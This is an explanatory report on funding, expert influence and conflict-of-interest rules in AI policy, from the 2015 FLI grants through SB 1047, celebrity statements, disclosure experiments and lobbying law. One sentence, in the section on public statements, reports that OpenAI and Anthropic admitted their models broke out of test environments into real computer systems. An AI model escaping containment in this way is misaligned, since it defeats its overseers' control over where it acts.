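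Researchers also had a large part in choosing the topics. A document on research priorities that came out of the conference became the basis for the grants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) promised confidential review by recognised experts and gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly exceeded its current abilities. That preference reflected concerns of the institute and Musk that few computer scientists shared then.

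About 300 teams asked for roughly $100 million. Expert reviewers invited the best quarter or so to submit full proposals, and a panel then chose 37 projects to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this, and one of its advisers, the AI researcher Dario Amodei, joined the panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) concludes that those four would probably not have been funded without him, so one reviewer may have decided more than a tenth of the grants. Neither organisation's account of how the panel chose includes Musk, but he required the institute to spend his gift evenly over three years, which made short projects harder to fund.

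The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a centre on AI policy. Three projects studied how AI systems could learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Others dealt with legal liability, autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI, and systems that detect situations unlike any they have encountered before. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) says that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, was somewhat under-represented. Pressure to keep budgets small may have led some strong teams to withdraw.

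Some of these lines of work did well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, describes a game in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, and the robot has to infer it from what the person does. The paper proves that the person should sometimes teach the robot instead of doing the task as well as possible. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen goals, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach. The idea that a machine should be unsure what people want, and keep learning it, has been prominent in alignment research ever since. But Musk's money paid for only part of the paper, since its acknowledgments list several funders, including the Pentagon's research agency.

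Another grantee, Paul Christiano, studied how an AI system could do what its operator would want without constant supervision. In 2017 he led early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies later adopted widely. He was already working at OpenAI when he did this work, so it is hard to say how much the grant contributed.

In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy judged that nine of the 37 projects looked promising and were unlikely to have gone ahead without the programme. Eight others, by people in the effective altruism movement, were somewhat likely to have happened anyway, as were at least some of the six on policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy also worried that some researchers had described work they already planned as safety research. It had low confidence in these judgments, and as a co-funder it had a reason to think well of the programme.

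*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers, suggests that ordinary science funding wouldn't have replaced the gift. In mid-2016, 63 per cent of those asked thought work on the dangers of highly advanced AI was less valuable than work on other problems in the field. Yet 47 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. Reviewers with those views might have funded work on reliability but would probably have turned down much of the rest.

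The programme's largest effect may have been to make the subject more respectable. A manager at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter, and Russell then argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. This is good evidence that the letter had an effect, but Open Philanthropy couldn't tell whether the grants played any part. Musk probably had more influence through helping to found OpenAI in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion from him and others, than through the $10 million.

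### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) revealed that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI.

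The donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were not experts on AI policy. The fellows often knew more about the technology than the staff around them, and Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the network would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also feared that licensing would protect the biggest companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy had financial ties. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would get only one chance to act on AI before it lost interest. If he was right, Congress could not spend the time it gave to extinction on other AI issues, even though experiments on the public have found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present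 harms.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't select people for their beliefs about AI risk and didn't send fellows to particular offices. He said offices needed technical staff partly so that corporate lobbyists wouldn't overpower them. Technology executives make a related argument, that AI is too difficult for Congress. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute calls this a "convenient narrative" that shifts accountability from elected officials to the industry.

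The fellowship tilted policy only if it attracted people worried about catastrophe, those people worked on AI bills, their advice changed the bills, and the changes lasted.

The evidence on recruitment is mixed. A programme document from August 2022 said the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it also welcomed ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy was open about its wider aims. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists among them finding and supporting capable people who want advanced AI to turn out well, partly by helping them with policy careers.

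The fellows' jobs also varied. At least two attended the Senate's first AI forum in September 2023. But Young's fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI, according to the senator's office. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee mostly worked on a law about computer chips and research, and the committee later hired that person full-time.

It is much harder to establish whether any fellow changed a bill. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Blumenthal would have heard of the idea anyway, because Sam Altman publicly asked his subcommittee for licensing in May 2023. By April, Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND had also shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for research on AI and biosecurity, although it denies that funders affect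 its conclusions. The fellow may have made little difference to the licensing plan, and Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole may have made more.

Congress never passed a licensing law. When Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published their plan for AI in May 2024, its most prominent proposal was to raise federal spending on AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. Long-term risk was one of many subjects in the plan, including jobs, elections and privacy. This counts against the fear that catastrophic risk would dominate the senators' agenda. The fellows may still have had an effect, since the plan might have covered catastrophic risk even less without them.

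Without a Horizon fellow, some offices could still have had a technical fellow from TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Nobody seems to have published a useful comparison of offices that got a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one, which would count the bills each office introduced and the questions each senator asked at hearings.

Heavy funding of opposing camps has polarised the field, according to Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy. She said in a 2026 article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resist it, and that civil rights get too little attention either way. Critics in 2023 had predicted a different effect.

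### California's two AI safety bills

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, undergo audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued those who didn't.

Both sides included experts and non-experts. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Musk and a large service workers' union. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco, and many startups and investors. Hinton and Bengio were well placed to judge what future models might do, but not how the rules would affect a small company. Investors knew more about small companies and had money at stake. Pelosi, who was not an expert on either subject, cited Li.

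A poll of 1,018 likely voters in September 2024 gives a rough idea of what all these names did to public opinion. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives these results:

| What the question presented | With supporters (%) | With opponents (%) |
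|---|---|---|
| The bill's contents and a short case from each side | 62 | 25 |
| Further arguments from each side | 54 | 28 |
| Prominent supporters and opponents, with their reasons | 48 | 33 |

The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 15. Hearing that Musk, Hinton and Bengio were in favour didn't produce a surge of support. But the pollsters changed the wording as well as the names and didn't assign the questions at random, so the names may not have caused the drop.

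The clearest influence on the bill came from Anthropic, which wrote in July to ask for changes. In August, Wiener removed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a disaster had happened or was imminent, and dropped a planned new regulatory division. The evidence of influence is close to conclusive because the changes matched Anthropic's earlier request and Wiener publicly said he had accepted several of its proposals. Anthropic was both an expert source on AI models and one of the few companies the bill would bind.

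The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. In late September more than a hundred people from the film and television industry, including Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom urging him to sign it. Their work in the industry had given them no expertise in testing AI models. The letter came too late to influence the legislature's vote, and it didn't persuade Newsom, who vetoed the bill on 29 September.

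Many people credited or blamed the technology industry for the veto. Newsom had heard its case, and earlier that month he had said he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, as many of the bill's opponents did. In his veto message, however, he mainly objected that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to cover, when smaller models used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. Investors who wanted fewer rules were unlikely to have asked for rules on small models too. Newsom may have used that argument as a respectable justification for a decision he made for other reasons. He may also have been reluctant from the start to burden an industry that pays much of California's taxes. The industry's opposition probably made the veto more likely, but the public evidence can't show that he would have signed the bill without it.

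Newsom then asked Li and two other scholars, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a working group on advanced AI. His choice of Li could have biased the result, since she had opposed SB 1047 and her startup had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that fought the bill. But in its final report of June 2025, the group recommended requiring developers to disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. It also favoured outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers.

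Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. The law does not impose SB 1047's broad duty to prevent catastrophes or require outside audits.

The working group can't take credit for everything in SB 53 that matches its report, because SB 1047 contained whistleblower protections and incident reporting a year before the report existed. The report more plausibly influenced the disclosure rules, since Wiener added them within weeks of the final version and said he was building on it. But the leading AI companies already published safety plans voluntarily, so disclosure was also the rule they would find easiest to accept. The experts also supported outside assessment, which would have burdened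 companies more, but their support didn't lead to a requirement.

Wiener would very probably have introduced another bill even without the working group, but it might have looked more like SB 1047, and Newsom might have vetoed it too. The group may have mattered most by giving Newsom a version he could sign without seeming to reverse himself. Some of the investors who had opposed SB 1047 later carried their opposition into the 2026 elections, in which Wiener won a seat in Congress.

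### Statements by famous people

Since 2023, two nonprofits have organised four widely reported statements on the dangers of advanced AI:

| Date and organiser | Demand or claim | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Future of Life Institute | Pause the training of more powerful AI models for six months | Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and thousands of others |
| May 2023, Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | More than 350, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
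| October 2025, Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and right |
| November 2026, Center for AI Safety | Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" | 92 named people at first, including Nobel laureates, mathematicians and novelists |

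The May 2023 statement had the strongest claim to represent people who build and study AI. The organisers labelled each signatory of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) as either an AI scientist or another notable figure. These labels are only a rough guide to expertise, since the physicist Max Tegmark is listed as an AI scientist and the security specialist Bruce Schneier as another notable figure. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign.

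The executives who signed knew their systems well but also had a stake in them. A warning about one's own product can seem more credible because it appears to go against the speaker's interest, but it can also make the product seem powerful. By September 2026, when Altman and Amodei were again warning about AI as their companies prepared to sell shares, critics were questioning their motives. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that such talk shifts attention from risks that already exist, such as military AI that kills people (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

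In October 2025 the organisers sought support from a much wider public, which suited what they were asking. Whether a superintelligent system would be controllable is a question for specialists, but everybody should have a say in whether to build one even if it were, and on that a Nobel laureate's signature should count no more than anyone else's. The text required both scientific consensus and public support, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

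The November 2026 list has the oddest mix of people. Of the 92 named on *The MisAnthropic Statement*, about a quarter, on a generous count, have built AI systems or done research on AI or its safety. They include Thomas Dietterich, who received one of the 2015 grants, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the paper about robots and shared goals. The rest include 13 mathematicians or statisticians, eight philosophers, several writers and a former prime minister of Nepal.

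The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. A Fields Medal in mathematics doesn't help anyone judge these claims about a company's conduct. Tyler Johnston probably knows more about them than most of the professors, because he runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises. Readers can also check the charge about weakened pledges without relying on the signers. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if safety measures were inadequate, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

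The organisers stressed that people who disagree about almost everything had signed. Agreement among opponents is usually better evidence than agreement among allies, because opponents are less likely to have copied one another, but these signatories may have agreed to different things. The phrase "self-serving regulation" would appeal to Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, a complaint Verdon is less likely to share. Some signatures also weren't independent, since eight of the 92 people came from three campaigning organisations or networks, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI. Several others run their own AI companies.

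None of the four statements has clearly changed a law. Companies ignored the March 2023 letter's call for a six-month pause, but some legislators responded to it. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they found parts of the letter too alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they called for a world summit on AI. The letter very probably influenced what they wrote, since they named it. It is much less clear whether the letter affected the Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021 and Parliament was already revising.

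British policy shows how easily people can give a statement too much credit. After the May 2023 statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the government was looking at it very carefully, and about a week later he announced the world's first summit on AI safety. The statement didn't cause Britain's taskforce on advanced AI, because the government had already committed £100 million to it in April. The statement may have helped to bring about the summit, but Sunak had discussed AI's risks in person with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind six days before it came out.

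Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement's single sentence in her main annual speech that September, when she also proposed an international panel of experts on AI. This is strong evidence that the statement gave politicians a respectable way to talk about extinction, but weaker evidence that it changed what they did.

No country has banned superintelligence since the October 2025 call. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban it, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shortly before explains the timing better than the call does. Coxon warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic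 had also admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Sanders cited the people building the technology rather than the famous people who had signed the call. The call may still have made his proposal seem less extreme.

*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reports that the signers timed the 2026 statement for Anthropic's stock-market debut and that Tegmark urged investors to think twice. The sale raised $81.3 billion anyway. The sale is a poor test of the statement's influence because the statement appeared only a day before trading began, when big investors had already decided how many shares they wanted. Stronger evidence of influence would be Anthropic restoring its commitment to pause, or legislators beginning to question the company about the pledges it had dropped.

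## Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules

Anthropic won changes to a California bill that would have regulated it, and David Sacks advised the President on AI while his firm held stakes in AI companies. Governments and organisations mostly deal with such conflicts of interest through disclosure (telling the audience about the stake), recusal (stepping aside from the decision) or divestment (giving up the stake).

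Suppose an official who owns $1 million of shares in a chip company has to decide whether the company may export to China. If she discloses the shares, she still makes the decision and would profit from approving the exports, but others can take that into account. If she recuses herself, a colleague decides. If she sells the shares, she can decide without a financial stake in the company, although she may still have friends there or hope to work there.

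These remedies don't give anyone knowledge they lack. If the famous investor in the earlier example is unreliable because he doesn't understand AI safety, selling his AI shares won't make him a better judge of it. Recusal and divestment can even make decisions less informed, since many of the people who understand AI models best work for the companies that build them.

### Advisers who admit a stake

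Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, so it is the most common. It protects an audience only if people know how much to discount the advice and the adviser doesn't give worse advice after disclosing. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested both conditions in an experiment with 147 students and six jars of coins.

Some students were estimators. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators written suggestions. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these a note in large type under the suggestion said so. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation,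 which has the same title, gives these averages:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

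Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $4 more when the note disclosed the conflict. The gap between their suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, which could be due to chance. The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right only because guesses that were far too high cancelled out guesses that were far too low. Estimators made larger errors and earned less with disclosure, though the evidence for the fall in earnings is borderline (p = 0.052).

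The jars weren't an ideal test, because students tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice sometimes moved their estimates closer to the truth. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), by the same researchers, used 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,000 on average when the conflict wasn't disclosed and $255,000 when they had to disclose it themselves. Estimators discounted the advice this time, but not by enough, and they again earned less with disclosure. A later replication confirmed that disclosure made the advice more biased. The replication alone found little effect on estimators, but its results combined with the original study's still showed that they lost money with disclosure.

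There are two likely reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. Some expect the listener to discount their advice and try to make up for it. Others feel that it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a follow-up in which people judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. It also mentions a smaller group of advisers who toned down their advice because they thought obvious exaggeration would fail.

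Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) paired 120 advisers with strangers who had to choose between two prize draws. Draw A had clearly better prizes, but some advisers would win something only if the stranger chose B. Of the strangers paired with these advisers, 42 per cent chose B when the adviser did not disclose this incentive and 76 per cent did when the adviser had to disclose it. After the disclosure, the strangers trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about saying no. With more valuable prizes, disclosure raised the share choosing B from 30 to 75 per cent.

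*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) identifies another source of pressure to follow advice after a disclosure: refusing can look like accusing the adviser of corruption. In the prize-draw experiments, people were less likely to follow bad advice when a third party told them about the conflict privately, when they chose in private, or when they could change their minds later. A senator may feel the same pressure when a donor mentions a stake over dinner, though the effect may be smaller for experienced politicians, who are used to refusing people. It would still be sensible for the senator to learn about the stake from her staff and decide after the donor has gone.

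Non-experts may gain authority by disclosing a conflict of interest. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive, though less so when they stopped to think about it. An investor who discloses his shares in AI companies may similarly seem to understand AI.

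### When disclosure improves advice

Advisers in these experiments couldn't avoid their conflicts, but those in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) could. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate the total. An adviser could choose to be paid $5 if the estimate was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

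Without disclosure, 63 per cent of advisers chose the payment that gave them a reason to mislead. Only 33 per cent did when they knew the other person would be told about the conflict. The advice became less biased, and the share of people whose estimates were within ten dots of the correct number rose from 14 to 35 per cent. In a further experiment with 248 advisers, 39 per cent accepted the conflict without disclosure, 23 per cent when disclosure was optional and 16 per cent when it was compulsory. Optional disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure, probably because the other person would learn that the adviser had chosen not to disclose.

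Disclosure rules should therefore do more good where people can avoid the conflict. A policy researcher who would have to announce an AI company's grant at every hearing might turn it down. Jensen Huang isn't going to give up Nvidia to advise Congress, and his stake is already well known.

Hearing from an adviser without a conflict can also help. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people then gave conflicted advice less weight, but only when both advisers' interests were disclosed, the biased advice was obviously biased, and people received the two opinions together. A congressional committee could meet most of these conditions by hearing both kinds of witness on the same panel. But it can't make the bias obvious, and real advisers often believe what they say. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments most favourable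 to disclosure make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

Disclosure has a downside when the advice is good. Sah and Feiler (2020) examined this problem in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, using six experiments with 1,766 people. Legislators could, for example, reject a sound technical correction from Anthropic because it also saves Anthropic money. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues that policy should focus on resolving conflicts of interest instead of only revealing them.

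### American ethics law and the Sacks waivers

A US criminal statute bars most executive-branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect their own finances. They can comply by selling the asset or recusing themselves. The nominee for US Chief Technology Officer, for example, promised to follow this rule in an ethics agreement filed with the Office of Government Ethics (2025). The statute doesn't cover the President or members of Congress. Members of Congress have to report share trades, but they can own shares in Nvidia and vote on chip exports.

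The law is looser for a "special government employee", someone who works for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Such employees can keep their private jobs, which lets the government hire experts who wouldn't give up a career for a few months' work. Sacks became one when he joined the White House as its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and he remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

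The White House can also waive the conflict rule if it decides an official's interest isn't large enough to affect the work. It gave Sacks two waivers in March 2025. According to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), they said he had sold or was selling most of his AI and crypto assets and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence him. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* reports that the crypto waiver covered "any conflict of interest" in matters affecting that industry generally, and that Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the waiver.

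Sacks gave up holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. Sacks replied that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

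Outsiders can't settle this argument. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that Sacks's financial disclosure form wasn't public, so nobody could check the waiver's claims. Whether a holding is substantial also depends on what it is compared with. For someone with $2 billion, a holding worth 1 per cent of his wealth is still $20 million.

The time limit was also hard to check. In a September 2025 letter, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked (U.S. Senate, 2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July. Craft Ventures said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only days on which he did the job. He eventually left the post after reaching the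 limit, according to AllMind AI's *White House AI czar Sacks to step down, moves to advisory role*, but he still has access as co-chair of the President's science council.

It's unclear whether divestment would have changed Sacks's advice. He pushed for Trump's order against state AI laws, but many people who owned no shares in AI companies also wanted one national rule. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that he was less bothered by the conflicts than by Sacks's judgment, an objection that divestment wouldn't have answered.

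### Advisory committees

The science council is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers most groups of outsiders that advise the executive branch. Such a committee must have a charter and members whose points of view are fairly balanced. It must announce its meetings, generally hold them in public, and make its papers available. But subcommittees that report to the full committee can usually meet in private, and they do most of the science council's work.

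Committee members who serve as special government employees are subject to the conflict-of-interest statute, but they may work on a broad policy that affects their employer if it affects the employer's competitors in the same way. This exception doesn't cover shares they own, though the government can grant a waiver for those if it decides that its need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. Members usually file their financial disclosures confidentially, so the public can't see them.

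Recusal would hardly work for the President's council, because R&D World finds that almost all the members have commercial ties to AI. If they all stepped aside from the council's report on AI risks, almost nobody would be left to approve it. Recusal works for a committee on which one member in ten has a conflict, but here the government would have had to avoid the problem earlier by choosing different members.

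### Lobbying registers in Washington and Brussels

American lobbying reports cover people who try to influence officials from outside government. They list the money, the issues, and the bodies the lobbyists contacted, such as the Senate or the Commerce Department, but not the officials' names or what the lobbyists asked for.

Lobbying reports also miss many influential people. Someone counts as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who works 60 hours a week works 780 hours in a quarter, so he could spend 150 of them lobbying without having to register. This is the main reason Huang's conversations with Trump reach the public through journalists rather than lobbying reports.

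The European Union bases its registration requirement on meetings rather than on a lobbyist's working hours. Organisations must join its Transparency Register before they can meet a European commissioner or a commissioner's close staff. The Commission then publishes the date, the subject and whom they met. Since 2025, the same has applied to meetings with all Commission managers. Members of the European Parliament also have to publish their meetings with lobbyists.

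When officials publish lists of their meetings, outsiders can count how many were with industry. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in *Byte by byte* (2023) that 84 of the 97 meetings senior European Commission officials had held on AI that year were with industry. Outsiders could not make the same count for the White House from lobbying reports. The Commission figures leave out phone calls, conferences and chance conversations.

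The EU also requires more disclosure about who funds nonprofits. A registered group that doesn't represent commercial interests has to name any donor whose contribution exceeds both €10,000 and a tenth of the group's budget. A think tank with a budget of €5 million would have to name a donor who gave €600,000, but not one who gave €400,000. Enforcement is weak, because organisations report their own figures and the usual penalty for false ones is removal from the register. A group that is removed loses its meetings but isn't fined.

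### Anonymous political donors

A US super PAC has to name its donors. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can give to a political nonprofit, which generally doesn't have to name donors unless they gave specifically for election advertising. If the nonprofit then gives to a super PAC, the public record shows only the nonprofit's name.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this route. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that by June 2026 the groups that favour stricter rules had received $20 million from Anthropic and millions more from undisclosed donors. On the other side, Leading the Future's super PAC had disclosed Greg Brockman's gift and $100 million tied to a large venture capital firm. But Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which announced a $10 million advertising campaign in 2025, doesn't have to publish a list of donors. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money,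 counted more than $1 billion in anonymous spending in the 2024 elections, $350 million more than in 2020.

One argument for letting donors stay anonymous is that an engineer at an AI company might want to donate to a campaign to regulate the company without her manager finding out. This argument is much weaker for a gift of several million dollars, which can change the result of a primary. A law could let small donors stay anonymous and require large ones to be named.

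Voters learn little from even complete records if the advertisements hide their connection to AI. The Los Angeles Times found that most of the AI groups' advertisements didn't mention AI. One praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. A viewer would have had to notice the sponsor's vague name, look up its filings and trace its funding before suspecting the advertisement had anything to do with AI. Requiring advertisements to name the sponsor's largest donors on screen would help that viewer more than another database would.

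### What funders and research groups publish

Some organisations disclose more than the law requires. The forecasting group Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. The listed donations since 2022 total about $50 million, of which almost $48 million, or about 96 per cent, came from Coefficient Giving. The page lets readers see how heavily Epoch depends on one funder, but it doesn't reduce that dependence.

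The page also lists paying clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not what they paid. Epoch says it will disclose any research sponsorship by industry, but it was late to do so for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, but some of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this until OpenAI announced a high score in December 2024. An Epoch director said afterwards that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and chip companies, which gives it a small stake in the industry it measures.

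According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, will by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient's funding of AI policy doesn't depend on what those companies are worth. The charity says Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

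The policy removes the chance of profit, but Coefficient may still have other reasons to want the companies to do well. It also cares about malaria, and if the shares double in value, a charity it supports will have twice as much from them to spend on mosquito nets. This motive is weaker than personal gain, and Coefficient could weaken it further by asking the charity to sell the shares immediately. The default also covers only Coefficient's and Good Ventures' investments, so it doesn't by itself deal with any stake Moskovitz holds personally as an early investor in Anthropic.

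The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, tries to avoid conflicts of interest by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two of the 12 people who recommended grants in 2026 were anonymous. Anonymity may protect them from angry applicants, but it also prevents applicants from checking whether either of them works for a rival.

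The OpenAI Foundation publishes less, and by November it hadn't named the recipients of its AI resilience grants. If a recipient now told a Senate committee that OpenAI's safety tests are adequate, the senators might have no way of knowing about the grant unless the witness mentioned it. American nonprofits must report most domestic grants in their annual tax returns, but with the usual extension, a return for 2026 may not be due until November 2027.

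### Company money among AI academics

University researchers, whom legislators often turn to as the independent alternative to company witnesses, may also have industry funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined AI professors at four leading North American universities and found that 52 per cent of those whose funding could be traced had received money from big technology companies. Among professors who had also published on the ethics of AI, the share was 58 per cent.

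The Abdallas compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of scientists, which helped the industry find sympathetic experts and look responsible. The comparison shows what company money could do, but their count doesn't establish that the money changed anyone's conclusions. The count also leaves out professors whose funding they couldn't find, because universities don't generally make professors publish a list of their funders.

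Newer studies count papers instead of people. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one author from industry rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) looked at funding in about 49,800 papers from ten conferences and found that the industry-funded share rose from less than 2 per cent in 2015 to more than 11 per cent in 2020.

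That is much lower than the Abdallas' 52 per cent, but the two figures are compatible. If ten professors have each written ten papers, and five of them have each had company money for one paper, then half of the professors have taken company money but it has paid for only 5 per cent of the papers. The share of papers is a better guide to how much research companies pay for, while the share of professors better shows how many expert witnesses might hesitate to criticise a past or future sponsor.

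The House of Representatives requires outside witnesses to disclose related federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not research grants from companies. A professor whose laboratory depends on funding from an AI company can therefore testify about regulating that company without disclosing that funding.

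## Expert review of research grants

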